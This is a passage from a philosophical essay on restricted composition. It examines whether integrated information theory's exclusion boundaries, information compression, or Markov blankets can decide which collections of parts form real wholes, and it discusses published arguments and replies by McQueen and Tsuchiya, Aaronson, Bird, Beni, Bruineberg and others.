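Marshall and colleagues' example with eight units shows more clearly where boundaries come from. Units A to E are strongly connected in a ring, F mainly influences itself, and G and H are strongly connected to each other but very noisy. Weak links join the three groups. The search finds F first, with φs = 0.49, then the ring ABCDE, with 0.12, and then GH, with 0.06. It divides the eight units into three systems of different sizes without a preset number of systems.

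They also build up the ring one unit at a time, from A to AB, ABC, ABCD and ABCDE. Intrinsic information rises with each unit, but φs stays low for the first four sets because the newest unit can always be cut off without severing a strong connection. When E completes the ring, this fault line disappears and φs jumps. Adding F, G or H creates a new fault line and lowers φs again.

In the film of the hammer, no single frame showed a change big enough to explain a new object. Here, adding the fifth unit makes such a change, because it closes the ring. This is the kind of sudden change Merricks had in mind.

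A film could still vary the strength of the connections smoothly. Suppose that the links between two pairs of units gradually strengthen until all four units together have more integrated information than either pair. The amount of integrated information may rise gradually, but the number of systems changes from two to one as soon as the whole exceeds both pairs. An arbitrarily small change in strength can therefore change how many systems there are, which is what Sider called hypersensitivity. IIT doesn't remove the hypersensitivity, but it gives a reason for where the switch happens, which no one can give for a cut-off of 1.34 millimetres.

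Whether a collection counts as a complex also depends on the scores of the collections that overlap it. The three units *a*BC score 0.13 and are not a complex, while G and H score only 0.06 and are one, because nothing that overlaps G and H scores higher. A collection's status can also change from one moment to the next, since φs depends on the present state. Barrett and colleagues expect the boundaries in a real system to shift constantly. A complex need only exist for a single step of the model, whereas a Friston blanket belongs to something that maintains itself over time.

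The exclusion postulate applies to grain as well as to membership. Albantakis and colleagues say one should search every unit size and time-step length and keep the combination with the highest φs. Whether that search has a definite answer for real matter is a separate problem.

### Why the highest score should exclude the rest

IIT needs a reason why a collection with φs = 0.13 should be excluded when an overlapping collection has 0.17. Ranking lower doesn't by itself rule a collection out, just as being shorter than the tallest building in a city doesn't stop the other buildings from existing.

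Albantakis and colleagues justify this boundary with the principle of maximal existence: "what exists is what exists the most". Roughly, they argue that to exist as one thing is to be irreducible to parts, and φs measures how irreducible a candidate is. Candidates that share units are competing accounts of how those units make up one thing. The candidate with the highest φs is the best supported, and whatever justifies accepting it also justifies rejecting the others.

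A companion principle, the principle of minimal existence, explains why integration is measured at the weakest cut. It holds that nothing exists more than the least it exists. A chain of strongly connected groups with one weak link is therefore only as unified as that link. The same principle explains why the theory takes the smaller of the cause and effect losses.

I think the minimal principle is easier to accept than the maximal one. If a collection can be divided at one cut with no loss, it is hard to see in what sense it was one thing. The maximal principle assumes that overlapping candidates compete. Someone who thinks that a cell and the animal it belongs to are both real will not see why the same matter can support only one of them. Albantakis and colleagues offer the maximal principle as a good explanation, which leaves open the possibility of a better one.

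Still, exclusion solves the problem of near-duplicates, such as a person and the same person minus one atom. These candidates overlap, so at most one of them can be a system. Barring exact ties, the postulate picks a single candidate, whereas a threshold would count millions of them as systems.

This criterion has a serious drawback. *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body* explains that, on IIT's assumptions, systems that are not maxima of integrated information exist at best from the perspective of some other conscious entity, and so do not "truly exist". This is a much stronger claim than that they aren't conscious. If the complex in a person's head consists of certain brain regions, the person's body as a whole is not a system in its own right.

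Experiments support some parts of the theory better than others. Barrett and colleagues describe studies in which researchers stimulated the brain with a magnetic pulse and recorded the electrical response at the scalp. In people who were anaesthetised, asleep or unconscious after a brain injury, the response stayed near the site of the pulse and looked much the same at every electrode. In conscious people, it spread widely and varied more. An index of this variety is reliably lower in deep sleep and anaesthesia than in wakeful rest, as IIT predicts. Doctors now use the index to assess patients who can't respond.

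These results are good evidence that consciousness goes with activity that is both integrated and varied, but they don't test exclusion. As Barrett and colleagues point out, the results fit weaker versions of IIT equally well, and arguably some rival theories. A brain that contained several overlapping conscious systems could give the same electrical responses, so for now the case for exclusion is philosophical.

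### The difference between φs and Φ

IIT 4.0 uses only φs to determine a system's boundary, then uses a similarly named quantity, Φ, to describe what is inside it.

To calculate Φ, one looks at every subset of the complex. A subset that specifies a cause and an effect within the complex, in a way that its own parts cannot, may contribute what IIT calls a distinction. For it to count, its cause and effect must also agree with those of the complex as a whole. The complex *a*B has three distinctions, one each for *a*, B and the pair. Where the causes or effects of distinctions involve the same units in the same states, there is also a relation between them. Every distinction and every relation has its own integrated information, and Φ is the total:

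Φ = Σ φ(distinctions) + Σ φ(relations).

The arrangement of distinctions and relations is supposed to account for what the experience is like, and Φ for how much experience there is.

A system that is hard to cut isn't necessarily rich in structure. A system is hard to cut when it has no weak point at which to divide it, and it is rich in structure when many of its subsets do something that their parts don't. Comparing candidates by Φ could therefore put the boundary somewhere else.

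This is easy to miss because Φ had a different meaning in earlier versions of the theory. In IIT 3.0, candidate systems were compared by a quantity also written Φ, but it was calculated by cutting the system and was not a sum of this kind. McQueen and Tsuchiya's proposal about composition uses that version. The meaning of "a maximum of Φ" can therefore depend on when the phrase was written.

### A ring that beats all of its parts

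Until recently, researchers could confirm that a system was a complex only by calculating the score of every candidate, which becomes impractical beyond about a dozen units. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (Mayeux, October 2026) gave the first proof that systems of every size in a particular family are complexes. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

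The system is a ring of N units, each on or off. A unit's next state depends on its own state and those of its next two neighbours clockwise. It turns on if an odd number of the three are on (the exclusive-or rule). Mayeux proved that if N is at least 8 and not divisible by 3, the whole ring has φs of at least 4, while every proper part has φs below 4. The whole ring is therefore a complex in every state, so its boundary doesn't shift as the ring runs.

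The condition about 3 ensures that each state of the ring has only one possible predecessor. In a ring of three units, which fails this condition, all the units depend on the same three values. They therefore always turn on or off together, and the eight possible states lead to only two. The current state then gives much less information about the previous one.

The proof is easiest to follow when every unit is on. An exclusive-or unit depends on all of its inputs, so if noise replaces even one of them, the probability of the unit's next value drops from 1 to 1/2, a loss of log₂ 2 = 1. The loss from any cut is therefore the number of units that lose an input they use. Mayeux calls these units damaged.

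The weakest cut is the one with the least damage per connection that it could sever. For a ring of eight, Mayeux's formulas give these values:

| Damaged units | Connections the cut could sever | Damage per connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.143 |
| 2 | At most 16 | At least 0.125 |
| 3 | At most 26 | At least 0.115 |
| 4, with the ring cut into arcs of 2, 3 and 3 units | 36 | 0.111 |

The cut into three arcs has a lower ratio than any cut that damages three units or fewer, so the weakest cut must damage at least four units, and φs is at least 4. The same comparison works for larger rings.

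Removing a unit from the ring leaves a gap that makes the rest easier to cut. Any proper part of the ring can be cut by separating off half of its units, counting back anticlockwise from the gap. Each unit depends only on units up to two places clockwise, so the units in this half depend mostly on each other. The first place past the edge is empty, so at most one of them depends on anything beyond the gap. This cut could sever a great many connections but damages no more than one unit, which makes it a serious fault line. Mayeux shows that a part with n units can therefore score no more than 4n/(n + 1), which is always less than 4.

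In the ring of eight, any seven units can score at most 3.5. The whole ring scores higher than all 254 of its proper parts, including the eight that lack only one unit. Near-duplicates like these make it hard to say which atoms make up a person. Here, applying exclusion doesn't require choosing between candidates with almost equal scores, because removing one unit makes the rest easier to divide. In larger rings the upper limit for a part gets closer to 4, so the guaranteed gap narrows, although the true gap may be wider.

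Φ behaves very differently in the same system. With every unit on, it is at least 26 million for a ring of 20 and at least 1.8 × 10⁴⁶ for a ring of 40. It is this large because every run of three or more neighbouring units is a distinction, a great many of these runs overlap, and each group of overlapping runs adds a relation. If Φ measures the amount of experience, 40 very simple switches have an extraordinary amount of it, which many people will take as a reason to doubt the theory of consciousness. The result is much less strange if Φ is used to decide which parts form a whole. Each unit depends on its neighbours all the way round, so it seems natural to count the ring as one thing.

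## Two published attempts to turn these boundaries into a rule for composition

McQueen and Tsuchiya propose that IIT's boundaries determine when molecules or planks make up a further object. IIT itself presents them as the boundaries of conscious systems, and someone could accept them as such without accepting this proposal. A second proposal began with the compression of information and now has a version based on the free energy principle.

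### Complexes and their parts

McQueen and Tsuchiya's rule grew out of two older answers. Van Inwagen held that only living things are composites, because only they maintain themselves. Merricks argued in 2001 that only conscious beings are, because only they have causal powers beyond those of their parts. McQueen and Tsuchiya think that both ideas are promising but need exact definitions, which IIT can supply. On their rule, things that do not overlap compose an object if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

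- They are a complex, meaning a local maximum of Φ.
- They have nonzero φ relative to a complex.

Φ here has its IIT 3.0 meaning. Small φ measures how far a set of units has a cause and an effect within its complex that the set's parts would not have separately. Its nearest equivalent in IIT 4.0 is the integrated information of a distinction, not φs.

The rule needs the clause about parts because exclusion alone would rule out too many objects. Under IIT 2.0, a complex excludes every collection that overlaps it, so it contains only the units that the calculation started with. If those units are simples, the region of the brain with the highest Φ contains no neurons, molecules or atoms. IIT 3.0 assigns sets of units within a complex their own φ values, which lets McQueen and Tsuchiya include neurons and molecules as parts.

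They work this out for AB, the pair of units that swap values. A affects only B. Replacing that connection with noise lowers the probability of B's next value from 1 to 1/2, a loss of 0.5, and the calculation for A's cause gives the same figure. So A and B each have φ = 0.5 relative to AB, while the pair has Φ = 1. The rule counts A, B and AB as three things.

The clause admits many composite objects. Suppose we update the rule to IIT 4.0 and apply it to the exclusive-or ring with 20 units, all on. Every run of three or more neighbours is a distinction, so the ring has at least 340 composite parts, including 20 that lack only one of its units. The rule therefore counts near-duplicates as objects again, but not as extra minds, because McQueen and Tsuchiya hold that nonzero φ relative to a complex is enough for existence but not for consciousness.

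The clause may be too strict at small scales. According to *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024), the units of a complex will typically be large, each made up of many smaller units. If the units of the complex in a brain are neurons, φ applies to sets of neurons and never to the molecules inside a neuron. The clause would keep groups of neurons but not molecules, unless the best description of the complex uses units at least as small as molecules.

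### Verdicts estimated from feedback

Nobody can calculate Φ for a lake or a flock of birds, so McQueen and Tsuchiya estimate where feedback loops are most common. In a feedback loop, what A does to B affects what B later does to A. A system without such loops has no integrated information. All their verdicts on everyday objects are estimates of this kind.

The rule agrees with common sense about classrooms and flocks. Students in a good class give each other plenty of feedback, but far less than occurs within each student's brain, so the students exist and the class does not. A starling in a murmuration (a large flock that turns together) matches its speed and direction to about seven neighbours, whereas a neuron in a typical mammalian brain exchanges signals with between 1,000 and 10,000 others. McQueen and Tsuchiya infer from this that each starling's brain has more Φ than the flock does,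 and therefore excludes the flock.

They are less sure about water. They suspect that an isolated water molecule has a little Φ and is a complex, and that a molecule in a lake has a little φ, so molecules exist either way. The lake might have more Φ than anything it is made of, in which case it exists too. But if no collection of its molecules has more Φ than a single molecule, there is no lake. The fish exist in both cases, since they are complexes and not parts of the lake. Whether a forest exists is also an open question, because underground fungal networks let trees exchange water, nutrients and information about insect attacks.

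The internet could in principle become more integrated than any brain, although its users might not want a network so hard to control. McQueen and Tsuchiya think that if this happened, people would probably still exist under the clause about parts, because their brains would have nonzero φ relative to the internet. But under IIT's usual interpretation, those brains would no longer be conscious.

Tables and chairs probably do not exist under this rule, because they have little feedback at any scale. At best, some of their molecules are complexes. McQueen and Tsuchiya reply that everyday familiarity is a doubtful guide to metaphysics. They also borrow van Inwagen's account of ordinary talk, in which "there is a table in the room" is acceptable because some simples in the room are arranged tablewise.

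These estimates are fragile. The network of two strongly connected pairs has loops throughout, yet Marshall and colleagues found that the whole scores lower than a pair, because the weak links between the pairs make it easy to divide. The amount of feedback in a collection is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to divide. The classroom case also has a gap, because McQueen and Tsuchiya move from students' brains to students, while the rule supports only the brains or regions of them. A student's whole body is unlikely to be a maximum of Φ, and it isn't part of the brain, so neither clause of the rule covers it. Defenders of the rule can cite van Inwagen as a precedent for denying that tables exist, but he accepted that living bodies do.

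### Simple grids that score high

The best-known objection to IIT is that very simple devices can have enormous Φ. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2014), in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, describes a system that multiplies a list of n numbers by a fixed matrix, working modulo a prime p. In effect, it treats the list as the coefficients of a polynomial and calculates the polynomial's value at a series of points. CD and DVD players use this kind of calculation to correct errors. However one divides the numbers into two groups, each group's next values depend heavily on the other group. For a version that repeats half the rows of the matrix, Aaronson calculates

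Φ = (n/2) log₂ p,

which is half of all the information the system can hold. With n at about 10¹⁴, this would exceed any plausible value for a human brain.

According to Aaronson, sparse networks from coding theory, in which each output depends on only a few inputs, have much the same effect as connecting every component to every other. His argument therefore doesn't require full connection, which might be impossible in a real circuit.

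In a 14-page response, Tononi complained that Aaronson had used an outdated version of Φ but accepted the conclusion. He went further, saying that even a flat square grid of exclusive-or gates would be conscious if it were large enough. Aaronson points out in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that the Φ of such a grid grows with the square root of the number of gates, so a million gates have a Φ of around 1,000, whereas a single line of gates has a tiny Φ however long it is.

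Tononi argued that science often overturns what seems obvious, such as the belief that the Sun circles the Earth, and that a theory should be judged by evidence. IIT explains, for instance, why people can remain conscious without the cerebellum, which has 69 billion neurons, but not without the cortex, which has only 16 billion. He also suggested that seeing a blank wall is a richer experience than it appears, full of locations and distances, and that a grid has the right causal structure to account for it.

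Aaronson replied that clear cases fix what a word means. If a new thermometer showed boiling water as colder than ice, we would conclude that it didn't measure temperature. He also noticed that Tononi treats it as established that the cerebellum is unconscious, which relies on the same kind of judgement that Tononi rejects for the grid. This complaint seems fair. The cerebellum might have an experience of its own that nobody can report, and the only reason to dismiss that idea is that it is implausible.

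The objection is much weaker when Φ is used as a test for composition. McQueen and Tsuchiya take no position on whether Φ also measures consciousness, and a grid of connected logic gates is a reasonable candidate for a single object. McQueen had earlier responded to the grid differently, in *Illusionist Integrated Information Theory* (2019). There he accepts that IIT implies some grids are more conscious than a human, and finds this implausible. He proposes keeping Φ as a measure of something physical while treating the felt quality of experience as an illusion.

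Still, Aaronson's thermometer objection applies to wholes as well as to minds. A table is about as clear a case of a whole as there is. If the grid qualifies as an object under some quantity and the table does not, that quantity may be an exact measure of something other than composition. McQueen and Tsuchiya themselves say that a main reason to restrict composition is to respect ordinary intuitions that nihilism and universalism ignore.

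### Wholes as compressed information

Bird (2023), in *Restricted Composition is Information Compression*, proposes a rule under which the table counts as an object. The rule starts from fastening, the idea that things compose an object when something holds them together. According to Bird, fastening matters because it correlates the parts' positions and movements, so that each part carries information about the others.

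For example, recording the position of every atom in a rigid chair with N atoms takes 3N numbers. But once someone has recorded the chair's shape, six numbers are enough to locate all the atoms at any later time, three for the chair's position and three for the direction it faces. This description leaves out the vibration of individual atoms, but Bird's rule allows some loss of detail. The full rule is that things compose an object when they are a maximal collection that can't be divided, and relevant information about the object efficiently compresses the corresponding information about those things.

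Majid Beni (2024), in *Constraining the Compression*, objects that compression often occurs without composition. A map compresses information about a country's regions, but the regions are not parts of the map. Requiring correlated movement doesn't help, since a model train carried inside a real train moves with it without being part of it. Beni also imagines a fleet that steers by the stars of the Little Dipper. The sailors can use the constellation as compressed information about the fleet's formation and course, yet the ships are not parts of the constellation, and there is no "shipstar" that includes both. Bird's rule is supposed to exclude such cases by requiring a maximal collection that can't be divided, but Beni finds no precise account of what that means.

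Bird could avoid the problem with the map by requiring the compressing object to be the one that the parts make up. But then we would need information about an object to decide whether that object exists.

Beni also objects to Bird's claim that whether information is compressed is an objective matter. The rule draws on Daniel Dennett's work on real patterns, and Dennett thought that two observers could disagree about which parts of the world are pattern and which are noise. Bird also narrows down "relevant" information by appealing to what explains things well. Beni asks why we need compression to find the objects if we already know which explanations are good.

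Beni's amendment limits the rule to self-organising things, so it does not apply to chairs. It also replaces the compression of positions with functional integration, or how well the parts work together. Drawing on the free energy principle, Beni proposes that the parts of a genuine organic whole cooperate efficiently to reduce their collective entropy, a measure of disorder. A living thing also compresses information, because its internal model captures the regularities in its surroundings without storing every detail. The amended rule resembles van Inwagen's restriction of composition to living things.

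Beni accepts that such wholes lack sharp borders and gives the example of *Armillaria ostoyae*, a fungus that spreads underground. Doubt about which threads belong to the fungus is as harmless as Merricks's case of Alice and her departing atom. But Beni doesn't say how efficient cooperation must be to form a whole. A loose network of threads could therefore be a borderline case of there being a fungus at all, which is the kind of vagueness that Lewis and Sider's argument relies on. Bird's "efficiently" has the same weakness. Beni also holds that nobody can step outside the observer's stance to check whether the boundaries are really there.

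### From a boundary to an object

Even a perfect boundary would leave a gap in the argument. If a group of units is harder to divide than any other collection that overlaps it, we still need a reason to think that those units compose a further object.

McQueen and Tsuchiya rely on the Eleatic principle, that to be is to have causal powers. A table passes both Plato's version and IIT's stricter one, since it holds up plates and gets scratched. McQueen and Tsuchiya exclude tables only by adding that a composite must have causal powers over itself, measured by integrated information. The Eleatic principle does not support this added requirement.

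Merricks would exclude the table for a different reason. On his view, its atoms acting together hold up the plates, and there is nothing left for a table to do. Integrated information does not give a complex anything further to do either. In IIT 4.0, the probability that a system in state u moves to state v is

p(v | u) = ∏ᵢ p(vᵢ | u),

the product of the separate probabilities for each unit, given the state of all of them. Someone who knows how each unit responds to the others therefore knows everything the system will do. The score φs compares the units acting together with the units acting separately. A nihilist can accept every score in the theory and say that a brain is just simples arranged so as to maximise Φ, much as McQueen and Tsuchiya say of tables.

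IIT's own defenders have a better answer. They think a complex is conscious, and a conscious being can't doubt its own existence. But McQueen and Tsuchiya can't use this answer while staying neutral about consciousness. If they adopt it, Aaronson's grid becomes a problem for them again, because a grid that exists for this reason has experiences.

The free energy principle faces a similar difficulty. Beni calls the amended rule non-arbitrary because organisms must keep their free energy low to survive. That is a reason to think an organism ceases to exist when its parts stop cooperating, but it doesn't show that its atoms then compose nothing, since a universalist will say they compose a corpse.

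The Φ rule may also presuppose the things it denies. McQueen and Tsuchiya describe a candidate as any object that exists according to universalism. If AB has less Φ than ABCD, applying the rule means comparing the two and concluding that AB doesn't exist as a complex. If AB has no φ, it may not even exist as a part. Taken literally, this is incoherent, because something that doesn't exist can't have a Φ value.

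The rule can avoid this by assigning scores to several units together. A and B can have a joint score without there being an object AB, just as three people can surround a tree without there being a fourth thing that surrounds it. This works only if the units exist, and the rule as worded excludes some of them. Van Inwagen's rule has a separate clause for single things, but McQueen and Tsuchiya drop this clause. Since everything trivially composes itself, their rule then implies that a lone unit does not exist if it belongs to no complex and has no Φ of its own.

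Cea, Negro and Signorelli (2024), in *Only consciousness truly exists?*, show what can go wrong when such units do not exist. In their example, A is connected to both B and C. AB has φs = 0.32 and AC has 0.28, so AB is a complex. C alone scores zero, so on IIT's account it does not truly exist. They then switch C on and connect it to itself, without altering AB. AB's score falls to 0.29 and AC's rises to 0.30, so AB stops existing because of a change to something that supposedly did not exist. They also describe an engineer who wires three logic gates into a system with φs = 0.42. If the gates scored zero before, the engineer has built something that truly exists from parts that did not.

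IIT's defenders might say that unconscious objects are collections of tiny conscious ones, which do exist. An easier remedy for the composition rule is to restore a clause for single things. This guarantees that the basic units exist, so C can affect AB and the engineer has something to connect. AB's existence still depends on how strongly its neighbours connect to each other, which is odd but no longer incoherent.

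### Existence and unity

Cea and colleagues suggest that IIT should allow at least some unconscious things to exist independently of anyone's experience. This points to a weaker use for both boundaries, as rules for unity rather than existence. We could start with the objects that universalists or common sense already accept, and use the boundaries to pick out those that hold together as single systems, rather than to decide whether some things make up a further object at all.

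Albantakis and colleagues word the principle of maximal existence so that it can be read as a rule about unity or about existence. They say that a complex has the strongest claim to exist "as one entity", and then that lower-scoring candidates are excluded from existence. The first statement needs only a rule for unity. Under such a rule, a pair of units could score lower than a larger group, and so not be one system, but still exist as a pair.

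The Φ rule avoids several of its problems if it is treated as a rule for unity rather than existence. All the candidates can exist before anyone compares their scores, so the rule doesn't contradict its own assumption that they exist. Tables also exist, although they are not integrated systems. A slight change in connection strength can still change which objects are unified, but it doesn't add or remove an object. Beni's proposal is also easier to accept as an account of what makes some objects organisms.

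The argument from vagueness threatens only the rule for existence. That argument relied on counting things in purely logical terms. With U for "is unified", the sentence that there are exactly two unified things is

∃x∃y(Ux ∧ Uy ∧ x ≠ y ∧ ∀z(Uz → (z = x ∨ z = y))).

This sentence contains U, which is not a logical word. Vagueness in "unified" can make it indeterminate whether there are two unified things, even though the number of objects is fixed, just as vagueness in "bald" can make it indeterminate how many bald men are in a room. So a rule for unity may have borderline cases, including Beni's fungus and de Vries's robots whose messages gradually speed up.

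The weaker rule doesn't answer van Inwagen's question, because something else has to determine which objects exist. It also undercuts IIT's argument for excluding lower-scoring candidates, which is that they have a weaker claim to exist. If they exist anyway, a defender of exclusion needs a new reason to deny that several overlapping objects can each be unified.

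## The objection that Markov blankets belong to models and not to the world

Markov blankets can settle which objects exist, or which are unified, only if they are features of the objects themselves. A boundary that moves when a scientist picks different variables fails the requirement that a rule should not depend on the modeller's choices. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that many boundaries in the free energy literature depend on the modeller's choices in this way. They introduced the terms "Pearl blanket" and "Friston blanket" because they thought Friston and others had moved from the first idea to the second without arguing for the step. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed 35 commentaries on their article, including one by Friston and several by his co-authors.

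### From an aid to calculation to a boundary

Pearl used Markov blankets to identify which variables could safely be ignored. Bruineberg and colleagues illustrate this with a house alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement, and movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, have agreed to phone the owner when they hear it, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when there is no alarm. The Markov blanket of John's call consists of the alarm and his tinnitus. Anyone who knows about both can estimate how likely he is to call, and learning about the cat would not improve the estimate.

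The alarm and the tinnitus form the Markov blanket of the phone call, but they do not surround it. The blanket also depends on what the modeller left out. If the battery in John's phone affects whether he calls, adding it to the network adds it to the blanket. A modeller would usually leave it out, because it is good practice to use the simplest model that predicts well enough.

According to Bruineberg and colleagues, Friston's papers of 2007 and 2008 still used blankets in this way. They trace the change to his work of 2012 and 2013, and especially to a simulation of a "primordial soup" in *Life as we know it*. Particles moved through a thick fluid and affected each other over short distances, through both mechanical and electrochemical forces. A third of them could not affect the others electrochemically. At the end of the run, Friston drew up a table of which particles electrochemically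 affected which, and found the blanket in three steps:

1. Take the eight most densely connected particles and call them internal.
2. Find their Markov blanket from the connections in the table. All remaining particles are external.
3. Within the blanket, call a particle sensory if an external particle affects it, and active if none does.

When he coloured the particles by type, the sensory and active ones formed a ring around the internal ones, much like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues do not find the ring surprising, because when forces are short-range and particles are tightly packed, whatever directly affects a cluster will be next to it. They also say that the number eight seems arbitrary and that it is unclear why the table records electrochemical influences but not mechanical ones. A different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have produced a very different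 table.

Their main charge is reification, or treating an abstraction as a concrete thing. The procedure finds a blanket in a table abstracted from a simulation, which is itself an idealised version of a real soup. But later papers attribute the blanket to real organisms. In 2018, for example, Micah Allen and Friston wrote that a system's boundary "can be described as a Markov blanket", which is harmless, but on the next page they wrote that a system's existence depends on conserving "its boundary, known technically as a Markov blanket". Other papers say that a blanket "induces" the independence of inside and outside. This reverses Pearl's definition, under which a set of variables counts as a blanket only if the independence already holds.

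Bruineberg and colleagues compare blankets to the contour lines on a map, which are not features of the landscape as rivers and mountains are. Kiefer and Hohwy reply in their commentary that contour lines do represent something real, since a walker who reads them correctly knows what elevation to expect. Similarly, a successful model can represent the structure of its target even if the target is not made of variables and arrows.

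This is a good answer to the charge that blankets represent nothing, but it doesn't show that they are boundaries. A contour line on a map can be accurate without marking an edge. The points on a 300-metre contour really are 300 metres high, but nothing on the hill separates the ground above the line from the ground below it, and the mapmaker could just as well have drawn a line at 310 metres.

### The hammer in the patient's blanket

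Bruineberg and colleagues use the knee-jerk reflex to show how the choice of network fixes the blanket. When a doctor taps a patient's knee with a small hammer, neurons in the spinal cord fire and the leg kicks. The patient can also move the leg deliberately, and a third person could move it by kicking it. Their network has these arrows:

- doctor's intention → hammer blow → spinal neurons → leg movement
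- patient's intention → motor command → spinal neurons
- someone else's kick → leg movement

The motor command comes from the patient's central nervous system, so it is clearly inside the patient. Its blanket contains its parent (the patient's intention), its child (the spinal neurons) and the child's other parent (the hammer blow). The hammer blow is therefore part of the patient's blanket, and on Friston's scheme it counts as one of the patient's sensory states.

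The hammer has to be in the motor command's Markov blanket because it gives information about the command even when the state of the neurons is known, although neither affects the other. Suppose that the hammer blow and the motor command each occur half the time, independently, and that the neurons fire if either occurs. Given that the neurons fired, the probability of a motor command is 2/3. Learning that the hammer struck lowers this probability to 1/2, and learning that the hammer didn't strike raises it to 1.

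Choosing a different inside does not help. If the spinal neurons are the inside, the blanket still contains the hammer, and it now also contains the other person's kick, which counts as an active state just like the patient's own movement.

One could object that the network is too crude. The hammer doesn't act directly on the spinal cord. It strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the neurons. Adding the muscle's signal as a variable between the hammer and the neurons changes the blankets:

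| Network | Inside | Blanket | Position of the hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Motor command | Patient's intention, spinal neurons, hammer blow | In the blanket |
| Original | Spinal neurons | Motor command, hammer blow, leg movement, other person's kick | In the blanket |
| With muscle signal | Motor command | Patient's intention, spinal neurons, muscle signal | Outside |
| With muscle signal | Spinal neurons | Motor command, muscle signal, leg movement, other person's kick | Outside |

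Adding one variable places the hammer outside the patient, which is more sensible. But the method gives no reason to stop adding variables. Bruineberg and colleagues quote Michael Anderson, who observed in 2017 that there is always a cause still closer to the brain, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse. Each refinement moves the blanket further inwards. In practice, refinement stops when the data run out or the model is good enough for its purpose, and neither shows where the patient ends.

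Both networks can be true of the same leg, however. Someone who knows the patient's intention, the state of the spinal neurons, and either the hammer blow or the muscle signal learns nothing more about the motor command from the doctor's intention. The networks conflict only when someone claims that one of these blankets is the patient's boundary.

Kiefer and Hohwy, who side with Friston, say that many sets of dependencies exist, some more interesting than others, and that this is no reason to doubt that each is real. In his commentary, Friston agrees that no blanket is privileged but denies that this makes the divisions arbitrary. He says there are "many ways of carving nature at its joints" and cites the knee-jerk example.

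This defends realism about blankets at the expense of the rule for composition. If the blankets in every accurate network are equally real, they are far too common to tell wholes from other collections, and someone who treats each one as the boundary of an object is close to being a universalist. Something besides conditional independence has to pick out the few that matter. (IIT also starts from a list of units, but it at least includes a rule for choosing between lists.)

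### Premises that would turn a blanket into a boundary

Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that we cannot infer a physical boundary from a statistical one by mathematics alone. We also need a premise about how the network relates to the world.

The boldest premise is that the world is itself a network of variables, so blankets are literally parts of it. Bruineberg and colleagues call this literalism. Menary and Gillett point out in their commentary that literalism is an old and controversial kind of metaphysics, with roots in Plato and Pythagoras, and not a replacement for metaphysics. Its defenders have to explain how a mathematical structure could have the causal powers of a real boundary.

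Nave argues in a commentary that even literalism would not give organisms the right boundaries, because there would be far too many overlapping blankets and because living things constantly replace their parts. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* renews its entire cell membrane in roughly four to ten minutes, so a blanket made of particular molecules would disappear long before the cell did. A blanket defined by the cell's lasting organisation could survive, but biologists would have to identify that organisation before they could calculate which parts of it are independent. Nave thinks cells are much more like the candle flame that Friston excluded.

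A more cautious realist says that blankets represent real boundaries but aren't identical to them. This realist needs a reason to prefer one network over another. Some philosophers look for one in the free energy principle. They say that the boundary of a living or thinking thing is the blanket around a system that minimises free energy. But in 2020 three researchers, two of whom also worked on the *Emperor* article, showed that this description also fits a steam engine with a Watt governor, a device that keeps the engine's speed steady. Others have applied it to the Earth's climate. For a rule of composition, circularity is a bigger problem than this breadth, because the principle assumes a blanket and so can't be used to decide where to put one.

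Kiverstein and Kirchhoff, who both worked on *The Markov blankets of life*, defend this cautious realism. They accuse Bruineberg and colleagues of a "literalist fallacy", the assumption that a model can pick out a real boundary only if the system literally possesses a Markov blanket. Scientific models nearly always idealise, and an idealised model can still describe a real process approximately. Kiverstein and Kirchhoff agree that scientists choose where to put the blanket in a model, but they argue that the choice is not arbitrary, because an interest in how an organism produces and maintains its own boundary guides it.

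In their response to the commentaries, Bruineberg and colleagues say they never meant to rule out such a view. They ask for a stable and non-arbitrary way to match a model to its target, and say that so far researchers have applied the formalism only to toy models, where the match is assumed. Kiverstein and Kirchhoff's defence has a further problem. If scientists use self-production to decide where to put the blanket, then self-production picks out the boundary and the blanket only records the result. For example, the water boatman's air bubbles counted as part of its blanket because the insect depends on them, not because anyone had calculated a conditional independence.

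### Choosing the variables before finding the blanket

Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Markov Blanket Trick*, make a similar objection as part of a wider case against the generality of the free energy principle. They restate it in their commentary on the *Emperor* article, using the example of an animal judging whether it can fit through a gap between two obstacles. A modeller could describe the environment by the position of each obstacle or by the width of the gap. If the modeller uses the positions, the animal has to infer the width from them, whereas if the modeller uses the width, the animal detects it directly. These are different accounts of what the animal perceives, and a Markov blanket can't be used to choose between them, because the modeller has to choose the variables before identifying a blanket.

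Some properties may not belong to either side of a blanket. Whether an animal can pass through a gap, for example, depends on both its body size and the gap's width. Raja and colleagues think perception involves many such relations, which span any division into internal and external states.

They also argue that explanations based on Friston blankets assume self-production. A model of what passes through a cell's membrane describes the cell's inputs and outputs, but it doesn't explain how the cell's own activity made the membrane. This argument undercuts Kiverstein and Kirchhoff's claim that blankets describe the process that produces an organism's boundary. Palacios and colleagues' simulations are only a partial answer, because the researchers built in the expectations that led the cells to form a blanket.

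*One person's modus ponens* (2022), a published reply to *The Markov Blanket Trick*, accepts that the original argument is valid but rejects one of its premises and appeals to more recent work on the principle.

De Vries's account of robot football also requires choosing the system first. The team's blanket consists of the states that interact with things outside the team, so someone has to know which robots are on the team before sorting the variables. The procedure can then check whether those robots meet the conditions for acting as one agent, but it doesn't find the members.

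Kiverstein and Kirchhoff respond that blankets can help when nobody knows the boundary in advance. Their example is the extended mind, the idea that a person's thinking machinery can include objects outside the body, such as a notebook. This is a good test because the boundary is disputed. Menary and Gillett observe that Jakob Hohwy uses Markov blankets to argue that the mind stays inside the skull, while Andy Clark uses them to argue that its boundary shifts as people engage with the world. A Pearl blanket is compatible with both views, and a Friston blanket would favour one of them only after somebody had shown that the blanket was the real boundary, which is what Hohwy and Clark disagree about.

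Facchin (2022), in *There is no "inference within a model"*, reaches the same conclusion about both kinds of blanket. The dispute is partly factual, for example over whether something outside the body could perform the function of a brain process, so neither side should be able to win by defining certain things as internal.

### Blankets as useful descriptions

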